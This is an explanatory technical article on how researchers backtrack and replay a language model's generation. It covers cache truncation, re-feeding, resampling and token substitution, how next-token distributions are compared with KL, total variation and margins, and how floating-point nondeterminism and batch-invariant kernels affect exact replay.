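# Backtracking and Replaying a Language Model's Generation: Measuring How Earlier Steps Determine Later Output and Attention

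## What does it mean to return a language model to an earlier token?

Researchers backtrack and replay a language model's generation to study how its earlier output affects its later output. They return the model to an earlier point in a text it has written, run it again from there with or without a change, and compare the two runs. This is possible because a language model writes in order, one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and because in most designs the text up to a given point determines everything the model carries forward from it.

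### How a model writes

The small pieces are called tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual vocabulary as a fixed set of common word segments, such as "cious" and "ing", with frequent words kept whole. Every token has a number, its token ID, and the model works on these numbers. For example, the sentence "Three plus four is seven, which is odd." has ten tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token. Suppose a user typed the first four as a prompt and the model wrote the other six.

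To write a token, the model processes the prefix, meaning all the tokens so far, and computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose the only plausible next tokens after "Three plus four is seven, which is" are "odd", "prime" and "less", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. At any other temperature the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, using a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's starting value, called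 the random seed, determines all the numbers it produces, so two runs with the same seed and the same probabilities pick the same tokens.

The software then appends the chosen token to the prefix and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end. In an ordinary model, only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this limits the information fed back at each step to at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. The finished sentence contains "odd" but doesn't show how close "prime" came to being chosen.

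### What the model keeps from earlier tokens

A transformer, the design on which most current language models build, is a stack of layers. It holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head computes three vectors from a token's current vector *x*: a query *q* = W_q *x*, a key *k* = W_k *x* and a value *v* = W_v *x*, where training has set the matrices W. (Many versions also add a constant to each.) For the token at position *t* the head's output is

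$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The numbers α are the attention weights. They sum to one, and each is the share with which the head draws on one token. The match between query and key sets the share, and the value is what the head passes on. In the example the model predicts "odd" from the vector at position 8, the second "is". A head there compares the query of that "is" with the keys of tokens 1 to 8, and if 0.6 of its weight falls on "seven", the value of "seven" enters its output with that share.

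Both sums stop at *t* because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the software sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. So "seven" gets the same vectors whether or not the sentence continues.

Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software can store these keys and values instead of recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, has separate entries for each layer and each token. The software doesn't need to store old queries because each step uses only the newest token's query, as Hugging Face's *Caching* explains. Generation starts with prefill, in which the model processes all the given tokens at once and fills the cache. In the next phase, decode, the model produces new tokens one by one, and each step adds one position to the cache. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the time saved with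 a small model on a laptop. Prefill of 3,774 tokens took 14.7 seconds, while one more step with their cache already in memory took 0.3 seconds.

### Cutting the cache and computing it again

Returning a language model to position *t* means recovering its cache for positions 1 to *t*. A researcher can truncate the saved cache to those positions, or discard the whole cache and have the model reprocess tokens 1 to *t*. In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same state. This can be shown layer by layer. The vector entering the first layer at position *i* depends only on token *i* and the number *i*. In every layer, attention at position *i* uses only vectors from positions 1 to *i*, and the other operations treat each position separately. So if the vectors entering a layer depend only on tokens up to their own position, so do the keys and values it computes and the vectors leaving it. Every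 cache entry up to *t* therefore depends only on tokens 1 to *t*, not on anything the model wrote afterwards.

Zhang makes the same argument for a cache that one party saves and another loads, and adds two practical conditions. The continuation's position numbers must continue from where the saved text stopped, and its mask must cover all of the saved text. In Zhang's test, a loaded cache and a fresh prefill produced the same 24 greedy tokens, with logits that differed by at most 0.02. The test was short and used only one model. The small difference in logits comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

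To get the probabilities for the token after "Three plus four is seven", the software has to keep the cache entries for the first four tokens and run "seven" through the model again. The probabilities come from the top layer's output at "seven", which the cache does not hold. Serving software may have to recompute more than one token, because it stores the cache in blocks. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, used a program with blocks of 16 tokens and chose only cut points at most two tokens past the edge of a block, so that nearly all of the resumed state was the original one.

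Some newer designs do not allow a cut at every point. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes large open models, including Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8, that combine attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer has no separate entry for each token. It keeps one state of fixed size and overwrites it as tokens arrive. By the end of the example sentence, the state after "seven" is gone unless the software saved a copy at that moment. These copies take a lot of memory. In Qwen3.5-4B, according to *Tandem* (2026), the recurrent state takes 50.25 MiB and the attention cache 32 KiB per token, so one copy takes as much memory as the cache of about 1,600 tokens. Other models have attention layers that cover only a sliding window of recent tokens. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) gives the rule for each type of layer: ordinary attention entries are reusable anywhere in the shared prefix,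 a sliding window needs the entries just before the cut, and a recurrent state is valid only at the exact token where the software saved it.

Processing the text again still works for all of these. An ordinary prefill does not work for the experimental model of Wang and colleagues, which feeds its top-layer vector back in along with each chosen token. The prefill leaves that vector out, so it builds a different cache from the same tokens.

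The equivalence also requires the same tokens, and the same text can correspond to different tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a model that wrote "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which the tokenizer split into "HAV" and "ING" when it read the saved text. Chat software can also change the text itself, because it wraps messages in a template before the model processes them. LMSYS (2026) found that applying the template a second time can trim spaces or drop the model's reasoning. Anyone who wants to return to the original prefix should save the token IDs.

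### Six operations that go by the name of replay

Papers and software use "replay" for at least six procedures. Suppose in each case that the run being studied is the example sentence and the researcher cares about the word "seven".

In re-scoring, the researcher gives the model all ten tokens and generates no new ones. Because of the causal mask, a single pass returns the next-token distribution at every position. This recovers probabilities that the text doesn't record, 70.5% for "odd" and 26% for "prime". The researcher can also read the attention weights from the same pass. Re-scoring doesn't show what the model would have written after "prime".

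Resuming means cutting the saved cache after "seven" and letting the model continue from there. Matteson uses this as the reference for the other methods because the cache holds the numbers the model actually computed when it chose its next token. Serving software also resumes routinely. *Tandem* describes a common way to speed up generation, in which a small component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. When the main model rejects a token, the software goes back to the last accepted one and resumes. Researchers have difficulty accessing the cache because it sits in the server's memory and the software may delete it at any time.

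Re-feeding needs only the tokens. The researcher sends "Three plus four is seven" as a new prompt, and the model computes its state again. Matteson quotes the premise from VinePPO, a training method, that one can reach any intermediate state "simply by re-feeding the partial context". The argument about the cache supports this premise, except for rounding differences. Resuming and re-feeding should therefore both show how the model continues from the same point.

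A single continuation is only one draw, however, so the researcher resamples to see how the draws are spread. They generate, say, a hundred continuations after "seven", each with its own seed, and count how many call the number odd. Re-scoring one continuation can't replace this count, because many wordings can lead to the same outcome ("an odd number", "not even"). The researcher then generates another hundred from one token earlier, before the model has written "seven". The change in the count estimates how much that token determined the outcome. Greedy decoding doesn't work here because it would produce the same continuation a hundred times.

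In substitution the researcher changes the text. "Seven" becomes "eight", everything after it goes, and the model continues from "Three plus four is eight". If it now writes "which is even", the later word depended on the written number. If it still writes "which is odd", the sum in the prompt may have been enough. Matteson puts a number on the effect for mathematics problems:

$$\hat A_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(a,c_k)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(a',c'_k)$$

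Here *a* is the original token at position *t*, *a′* is its replacement, *c* and *c′* are sampled continuations, and *R* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With four continuations on each side, three correct answers after the original and one after the replacement give an effect of 0.5. The same procedure works for a whole sentence. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) is a tool for doing this interactively with program code. It shows the probabilities, the runner-up tokens and the attention weights at each step, lets the user replace any token, and keeps the original and new versions as branches of a tree. A researcher can also keep the later words and recompute their probabilities after the replacement, for example to see how likely "odd" is after "eight, which is".

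Editing the internal state changes the stored numbers but not the text. The researcher might set the keys and values of "seven" to zero to test whether later tokens rely on those entries. Yu and colleagues zeroed entire caches in a task that required finding one fact in a long text. Zeroing the attention cache lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, while zeroing the recurrent states lowered it by at most one percentage point.

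### When the model itself goes back

In research on reasoning models, "backtracking" means something else. These models write out long working before they answer, often with phrases like "Wait, let me check". *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts it as a backtrack when the model retracts a conclusion, revisits an assumption, redoes a derivation or switches to a different approach. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) lists "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" as typical markers.

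When a model backtracks in its own reasoning, its computation still moves forward. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines this kind of backtracking as a return from state *i* of the reasoning to an earlier state *j*, which is a fair description of the argument but not of the computation. If a model writes "Three plus four is eight. Wait, it is seven", the word "eight" stays in the prefix, its entries stay in the cache, and every later token can still draw on it. When an experimenter backtracks, the experimenter removes "eight" and the model continues as if it had never written it. The term "backtracking" is also used for models that reason in hidden vectors without writing. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps, another then leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer.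 Here too, the computation only moves forward. From here on, "backtracking" means what the experimenter does unless noted otherwise.

### When the model has acted

When a language model is an agent, meaning it uses tools such as a file system or a web browser, cutting its text back to an earlier token does not undo its actions. If an agent sends an email and the researcher cuts the transcript just before that step, the model has no record of the email, but the recipient still has it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's text and working files together at each step and restores both. It reverts edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also inserts a summary of the failed attempt into the restored text. The summary helps the agent finish its task, but it makes the new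 run a replay from a changed prefix, which would spoil a measurement of what the original prefix determined.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, can "replay" a run from a saved checkpoint or "fork" it, which means replaying it with a modified state. Both keep the saved results of the steps before the checkpoint and rerun the steps after it, including requests to outside services, which may return something different the second time. If a researcher changes one token and the agent reaches a different outcome, the cause could therefore be the token or the service's new reply. Recording the replies from the first run and reusing them rules out the service as a cause, but only as long as the agent keeps making the same requests.

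## How are the next-token probabilities of two runs compared?

After a replay, the researcher has two runs and, at every position, a next-token distribution from each. Comparing the distributions requires a measure that reduces their difference to one number, and every such measure loses some information. The table shows two invented cases for the prefix "Three plus four is seven, which is", again with "odd", "prime" and "less" as the only candidates.

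| | Close race | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original run (odd, prime, less) | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Replay (odd, prime, less) | 0.485, 0.495, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Change in log-probability of "odd" | −0.030 | −0.118 |
| KL divergence | 0.0005 | 0.037 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability of "odd" minus that of "prime" | 0.041, then −0.020 | 2.42, then 1.67 |
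| Greedy choice | changes to "prime" | stays "odd" |

By KL divergence the second change is about 80 times larger than the first, yet only the first changes what the model writes.

### Measures at a single position

The simplest measure is the change in the log-probability of the token the original run chose, expressed in nats if the logarithm is natural. The sum of these changes over a text is the change in the text's log-probability. The measure ignores every other token. Suppose the original run chose "odd", and its probability stays at 0.45 while that of "prime" rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of a third token falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The measure is zero, but greedy decoding now selects "prime".

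KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. For an original distribution *p* and a replay distribution *q* it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is the log-probability that a token loses in the replay, averaged over the tokens the original run could have drawn. In the close race, "odd" contributes 0.01523, "prime" contributes −0.01477 and "less" contributes 0, for a total of 0.00046 nats. In the clear lead, the terms are 0.10600, −0.05029 and −0.01833, which sum to 0.037 nats.

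KL depends on which run comes first. With the two distributions of the clear lead swapped, it is 0.046 instead of 0.037. It also becomes infinite if the replay gives zero probability to a token that the original run could have drawn. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the midpoint *m* of the two distributions and averages KL(*p*‖*m*) and KL(*q*‖*m*), so it is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. Neither divergence shows which tokens gained or whether their order changed. (Both formulas also work for attention weights, which sum to one as well, though a difference there needs its own interpretation.)

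Small KL values are hard to compute accurately. In the close race, two terms of about 0.015 almost cancel, and rounding them to three decimal places gives a result of zero. Computers round far more finely, but many replays differ far less than in this example. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared cached decoding with a full pass of the same model. In the 16-bit number format FP16, the true KL was 0.000018 nats, and the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was off by more than 600%. The function can also return negative values, although true KL is never negative. Setting these to zero, a common recommendation, leaves the wrong positive values uncorrected. Yang and colleagues compute KL directly from the logits, which brought the error below 0.05%.

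### Why the margin decides whether a shift becomes visible

Greedy decoding always picks the leading token. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that this choice changes, or flips, exactly when another token gains more on the leader, in logits, than the gap that separated them. At temperature 1, a gap in logits equals a gap in log-probability, because the softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same sum. The margin is the gap between the leader and the second-placed token. In the close race, the margin is 0.041 nats and "prime" gains 0.061 on "odd", so the choice flips. In the clear lead, "prime" gains 0.75, twelve times as much, but the margin is 2.42, so "prime" does not change the choice.

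The shift between the two nearly tied tokens looks negligible in KL because KL grows with the square of a small change. Felicio (2026) explains in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that if a disturbance moves every logit by an amount proportional to ε, the margin changes in proportion to ε and KL in proportion to ε². Halving the disturbance therefore halves the change in the margin but quarters the KL.

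Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, doesn't have this problem. Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap in probability (not log-probability) between the top two tokens. In the close race, half the gap is 0.01 and the total variation is 0.015, so a flip is possible, but in the clear lead, half the gap is 0.41 and the total variation is 0.10, so a flip is impossible. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions that flipped was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

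Total variation is also useful when the software samples tokens. Suppose both runs use the same random number and pick a token by where that number falls in the cumulative probabilities. In the close race, they write different tokens only if the number falls between 0.485 and 0.50, which happens 1.5% of the time.

The most likely token usually leads the runner-up by a wide margin. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured this margin at 2.6 million positions and found medians of 4 to 19 nats, depending on the model. About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats. Below that level, the share of positions at risk was roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, so making the disturbance ten times smaller cuts the number of flipped tokens to about a tenth rather than eliminating them.

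Du and colleagues tested whether the margin or the size of the disturbance matters more. They ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The outputs differed on 59 problems. The numerical error in the last layer was no larger on these problems than on the other 41 (1.02 against 1.14), but the margin at the step they examined was much smaller (0.04 against 5.7), and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. A coarse number format can give two tokens the same logit, and the software's tie-breaking rule then picks between them.

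This comparison alone doesn't prove that small margins cause the flips, since an uncertain model might differ in other ways. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained a model to keep its top two logits further apart, and flips between runs with different batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) fell by 35%. Accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so the training changed more than the margins. The remaining flips occurred at the same median gap as before, 0.125, as one would expect if the disturbance had stayed the same.

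The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of an effect's size. The same disturbance produces many flips in a text where the top two tokens are often close in probability, and none in a text where they never are. It makes sense to report the margin along with KL or total variation. The margin is also easier to obtain. Cooper and colleagues read it from the five highest log-probabilities at each position, while KL in principle needs the whole vocabulary. But Felicio used only the 64 most likely tokens plus one combined entry for the rest, and the full-vocabulary KL was typically only 0.3% larger.

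### The first differing token and the alignment rule

The position of the first differing token can be found from the two texts alone. Du and colleagues found medians of 34 to 50 tokens for most of their models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that with more precise arithmetic the first difference comes later, or never. For a single prompt, however, the position depends heavily on where the two most likely tokens first have nearly equal probabilities. It does not show how large the disturbance is at other positions or how much the texts differ afterwards.

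The first position where two runs draw different tokens is the last position at which the researcher can compare their distributions directly. Suppose two runs have exactly the same distribution after "which is", but one draws "odd" and the other draws "less". After "odd", the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a full stop and 0.01 to "than". After "less", it gives 0.01 to a full stop and 0.99 to "than". The KL at the next position is therefore 4.5 nats, all of it due to the different text, since the two runs took place under identical conditions. If the conditions had also differed, the KL would combine their effect with the effect of the text, and the researcher could not separate the two from the KL alone.

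This gives the alignment rule: compare next-token distributions only where both runs have the same preceding text, apart from any change the researcher made on purpose. Cooper and colleagues follow it by measuring changes in the margin only up to the first differing token. The rule also has a mathematical basis. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), which is about training one model to imitate another, derives the KL between two distributions *P* and *Q* over whole texts:

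$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

In every term, both models continue the same prefix *y*<sub><*t*</sub>, which comes from *P*. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that KL(*p*‖*q*) should be computed on text from *P* and KL(*q*‖*p*) on text from *Q*. If these pairings are swapped, the terms do not in general add up to either whole-text KL.

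Comparing two runs only up to their first difference can discard most of the text. Re-scoring one text, usually the original run's, under both conditions makes it possible to compare every position. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and a compressed copy, and the copy's top token matched the original text at 98.1% of 6,531 positions. Even at that match rate, if the mismatches were scattered at random, half of the copy's freely generated runs would differ from the original by about the 36th token. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), a low-precision copy of a small model generated text freely on 150 problems, and its output first differed from the high-precision version's at a median index of 2 tokens.

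### How one early flip inflates an average

Suppose a change of conditions produces a KL of 0.0005 at each of 100 positions of a fixed text. Re-scoring gives the correct average, 0.0005. If both runs instead generate freely, first differ at token 5, and have a KL of 4.5 at each of the 95 positions after it, the average is 4.3. If they first differ at token 90, the average is 0.45. The effect of the change is the same in both cases, but the averages differ almost tenfold because the runs first differ at different tokens.

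*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) probably ran into this problem. It compared answers that three models generated in FP16, once with the KV cache and once recomputing the whole prefix at every step. The average KL over 128 steps was between 10.7 and 12.8, which the paper attributes to rounding errors that accumulate in the cache. The texts differed in every pair of runs, and in most pairs from the first generated token, so nearly all of the average comes from positions where the two runs were continuing different texts. In a separate test over 32 steps, with a flip rate of about 1%, the FP16 average was about 0.11. Yang and colleagues measured 0.000018 in a similar comparison. The models and set-ups differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 10.7 comes from rounding, but they make rounding alone an unlikely explanation.

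Even on a fixed text, an average doesn't show how divergence is spread across positions. A KL of 0.01 at each of 100 positions has the same mean as a KL of 1 at one position and 0 at the rest. Felicio found that on GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, a few positions account for most of the divergence. For pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, average KL put the pair in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when they were not. Total variation got the order wrong in 1.3% of the latter cases. Average KL is therefore suitable for comparing two changes on one text, but much less suitable for comparing results from different texts.

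When a token is replaced, re-scoring the later words leaves out any influence the replacement would have had by changing those words. For example, with "eight" in place of "seven", the model might have written "which is even" and then reasoned from that. Only free continuations include this influence.

### Next token, wording and final answer

Free continuations can differ in their next token, overall wording or final answer, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the others. If the question is "What is three plus four?", a replay that writes "prime" instead of "odd" has a different next token and different wording, but the answer is still seven. In the clear-lead case, the next-token distribution changes but the greedy token stays the same, and the wording may never change.

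Du and colleagues measured how often two runs produce the same tokens and how often they reach the same result. With TinyLlama on GSM8K, BF16 and FP16 produced identical token sequences on 41% of problems and the same final answer on 58%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, on programming problems, the token sequences matched on only 26.2%, but the programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%.

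On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 19 of the 100 problems changed between correct and incorrect. Ten were correct only in FP16 and nine only in BF16. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting such changes, which it calls flips, because they can cancel out in total accuracy. To find out whether an earlier step affected the answer, a researcher has to compare answers problem by problem. When the continuations are sampled, some of these differences will be sampling error.

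KL on its own can't show whether answers got better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model. Among the 17 closest to the original, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of problems whose correctness changed, but zero with the benchmark score. Felicio reports that two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same rate of token flips, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

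## Why does an unchanged replay give different numbers, and what removes the difference?

If a researcher replays a greedy run from one of its own prefixes and changes nothing, all of these measures should show no difference, but often they do. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change between runs. When two tokens are nearly tied, this slight difference is enough to change the text. Before attributing a difference to an earlier token, a researcher therefore has to know how much the output changes when the replay is left unaltered.

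### A small sum with two answers

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats such as BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives a result that also rounds down to 1. With rounding, addition is therefore no longer associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* does not always equal *a* + (*b* + *c*).

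The 32-bit format FP32 has steps 65,536 times finer, and in this example both orders give the same FP32 result. The order can still change FP32's last digits, as it does for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, and an attention head's output is a sum over all the tokens so far. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much rounding errors in these sums affect the logits of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the gap between the two highest logits at 32,640 positions.

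| Format | Step between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2 | Typical change in the gap | Flipped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 0.011 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.00000012 | 0.000012 | 0 |

Running the texts alone a second time flipped no tokens, so the flips come from the batch. The smallest non-zero change was exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, matching the ratio of their rounding steps. At about half of the positions in both 16-bit formats, the gap did not change because the error was smaller than one step and disappeared in rounding.

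### Why the order changes

A GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, divides each calculation among many cores working in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the timing of these cores is not the usual cause of the differences, though people often blame it. Timing would matter if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, because the order of the additions would then depend on which core was fastest. Running a text through a language model normally involves no additions of this kind, which are called atomic adds. Libraries instead combine the cores' partial sums in a fixed order, with almost no loss of speed. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

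The numbers differ because the batch size varies. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a GPU, adds numbers in an order that depends on the input size. Suppose each output number is a sum of 4,000 products. With hundreds of rows to process, each core can take its own rows and add all 4,000 products for each output. With only one row, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel gives 1,000 products to each of four cores and then adds the four partial sums. Rounding then happens at different points, so the same products can give a different total.

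On a shared server, the batch also contains whatever other people have requested at that moment. The server would return the same numbers if it received the same set of requests again, but a single user can't arrange this, so the output looks random to them.

The order also depends on how many tokens of one text the model processes together. Re-feeding changes that number, because tokens that the model originally produced one by one in decode now go through prefill as a group. Some attention kernels also process cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of fixed length. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with 80 cached tokens, 48 new ones and blocks of 32. The cached tokens need three blocks and the new ones two, while the same 128 tokens without a cache need only four, so the kernel groups the terms of the sum differently.

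Long caches cause a further difference. During decoding, each text has only one new query, so the kernel keeps the cores busy by dividing the cache among them. It might divide 1,000 cached positions into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and two parts of 500 when it is busy. Resuming from a saved cache keeps the original numbers for the prefix, but the numbers for later tokens can still differ because the cache may be divided differently.

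These differences come from a small set of possible orders and are not random noise. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the kernels used the same order for all three. In another, with texts of 512 tokens, batch size made no difference. With texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the positions changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none did in a batch of 32. A researcher who tested a replay only on 512-token texts would conclude that it was exact. Two replays can also match each other exactly but differ from the original run, if both use an order that the original did not.

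### Kernels that keep the order fixed

Kernels are batch-invariant if they add the terms for each token in the same order regardless of what else they process. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three transformer operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, they use one method for all input sizes. For attention, they write the new keys and values into the cache before computing anything, so that the boundary between old and new tokens doesn't affect the order of addition. They also split the cache into parts of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of parts. A cache of 1,000 positions always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

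To test the kernels, the lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, this gave 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical until token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

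The lab also studied re-scoring in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another re-scores it to train the model. The KL divergence between the two programs' distributions was usually around 0.001, and it fell to exactly zero after the lab matched their arithmetic. So re-scoring can recover the exact probabilities from the original run, but only if both programs add numbers in the same order.

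Fixing the order makes generation slower. A server running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The loss can be greater when only some requests need deterministic results, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. With eleven requests running, throughput was 931 tokens per second in normal mode but 415 when one of them required determinism.

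Batch invariance also does not guarantee the same results on different machines. A different GPU or software version can still add numbers in a different order, so the researcher has to keep both the same between the original run and the replay.

### Using more precise numbers

Yuan and colleagues instead made the rounding errors smaller. (A later version of their paper is *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) They ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, more than 90% of the problems led to different texts in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. They attribute the changing order to the scheduling of threads. But their experiments compared different batch sizes and hardware, so the results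 fit Thinking Machines Lab's explanation just as well.

One example in the paper shows how coarse BF16 is. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, both had about 46.6%, and the model chose "have". By the softmax formula, the two logits were 0.125 apart in the first run and almost equal in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a one-step change in one logit could have erased the lead of "know".

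The differences also affected accuracy. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the BF16 figure was 1.7. Long reasoning contains more tokens, so there are more places where two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the exact figures depend on a few answers.

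FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, reduces the memory by storing the model's weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems led to different texts. LayerCast and FP32 make differences rare, while batch-invariant kernels remove them on one machine. Neither LayerCast nor FP32 can reproduce an earlier BF16 run, because the more precise calculation can pick the other token in a near-tie. The researcher therefore has to generate the original run with the same method as the replay.

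A replay can also differ from the original run because it uses a different 16-bit format. Across several models and benchmarks, Du and colleagues found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs within one format were identical to the last bit. So even if a run repeats exactly on one machine, someone who loads the same model in the other format may get different text.

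### Correcting only the tokens at risk

Since only near-ties can flip, it may be enough to compute those more precisely. Du and colleagues recalculated the last matrix multiplication, which turns the top-layer vector into logits, in FP32 wherever the gap between the top two logits was below 0.001. This applied to about 1% of positions and added less than 4% to the running time. The share of GSM8K problems for which TinyLlama wrote the same text in BF16 and FP16 rose from 41% to 63%.

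Using more FP32 helped only when the entire calculation ran in it. Recalculating the logits in FP32 at every position took about 2.5 times as long and gave 60% agreement, which is not clearly different from 63% on 100 problems. Also using FP32 in some of the layers below reduced agreement to 44%, because, according to Du and colleagues, this shifts the logits at positions where the two formats had agreed. Running the entire calculation in FP32 raised agreement to 88%. The remaining differences probably come from the stored weights, which BF16 and FP16 round differently.

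The selective method corrects only errors from the last multiplication. In 29 of the 59 problems where the texts differed, the gap was already above the threshold at the first difference, because errors from the layers below had moved the logits further apart. The method stopped helping once the batch contained eight or more texts.

LLM-42 can guarantee identical output by checking every token. The server first generates a group of tokens in the ordinary, fast way, then runs them through the same model again in one pass of fixed size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. It keeps all the tokens up to the first mismatch, if there is one. There it takes the next token from the check, deletes the rest and continues, so the server backtracks and resumes in the sense of the previous sections. It also replaces the cache entries from the fast run with those from the check, even when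 all the tokens match, because small differences in the cache could otherwise change a later token.

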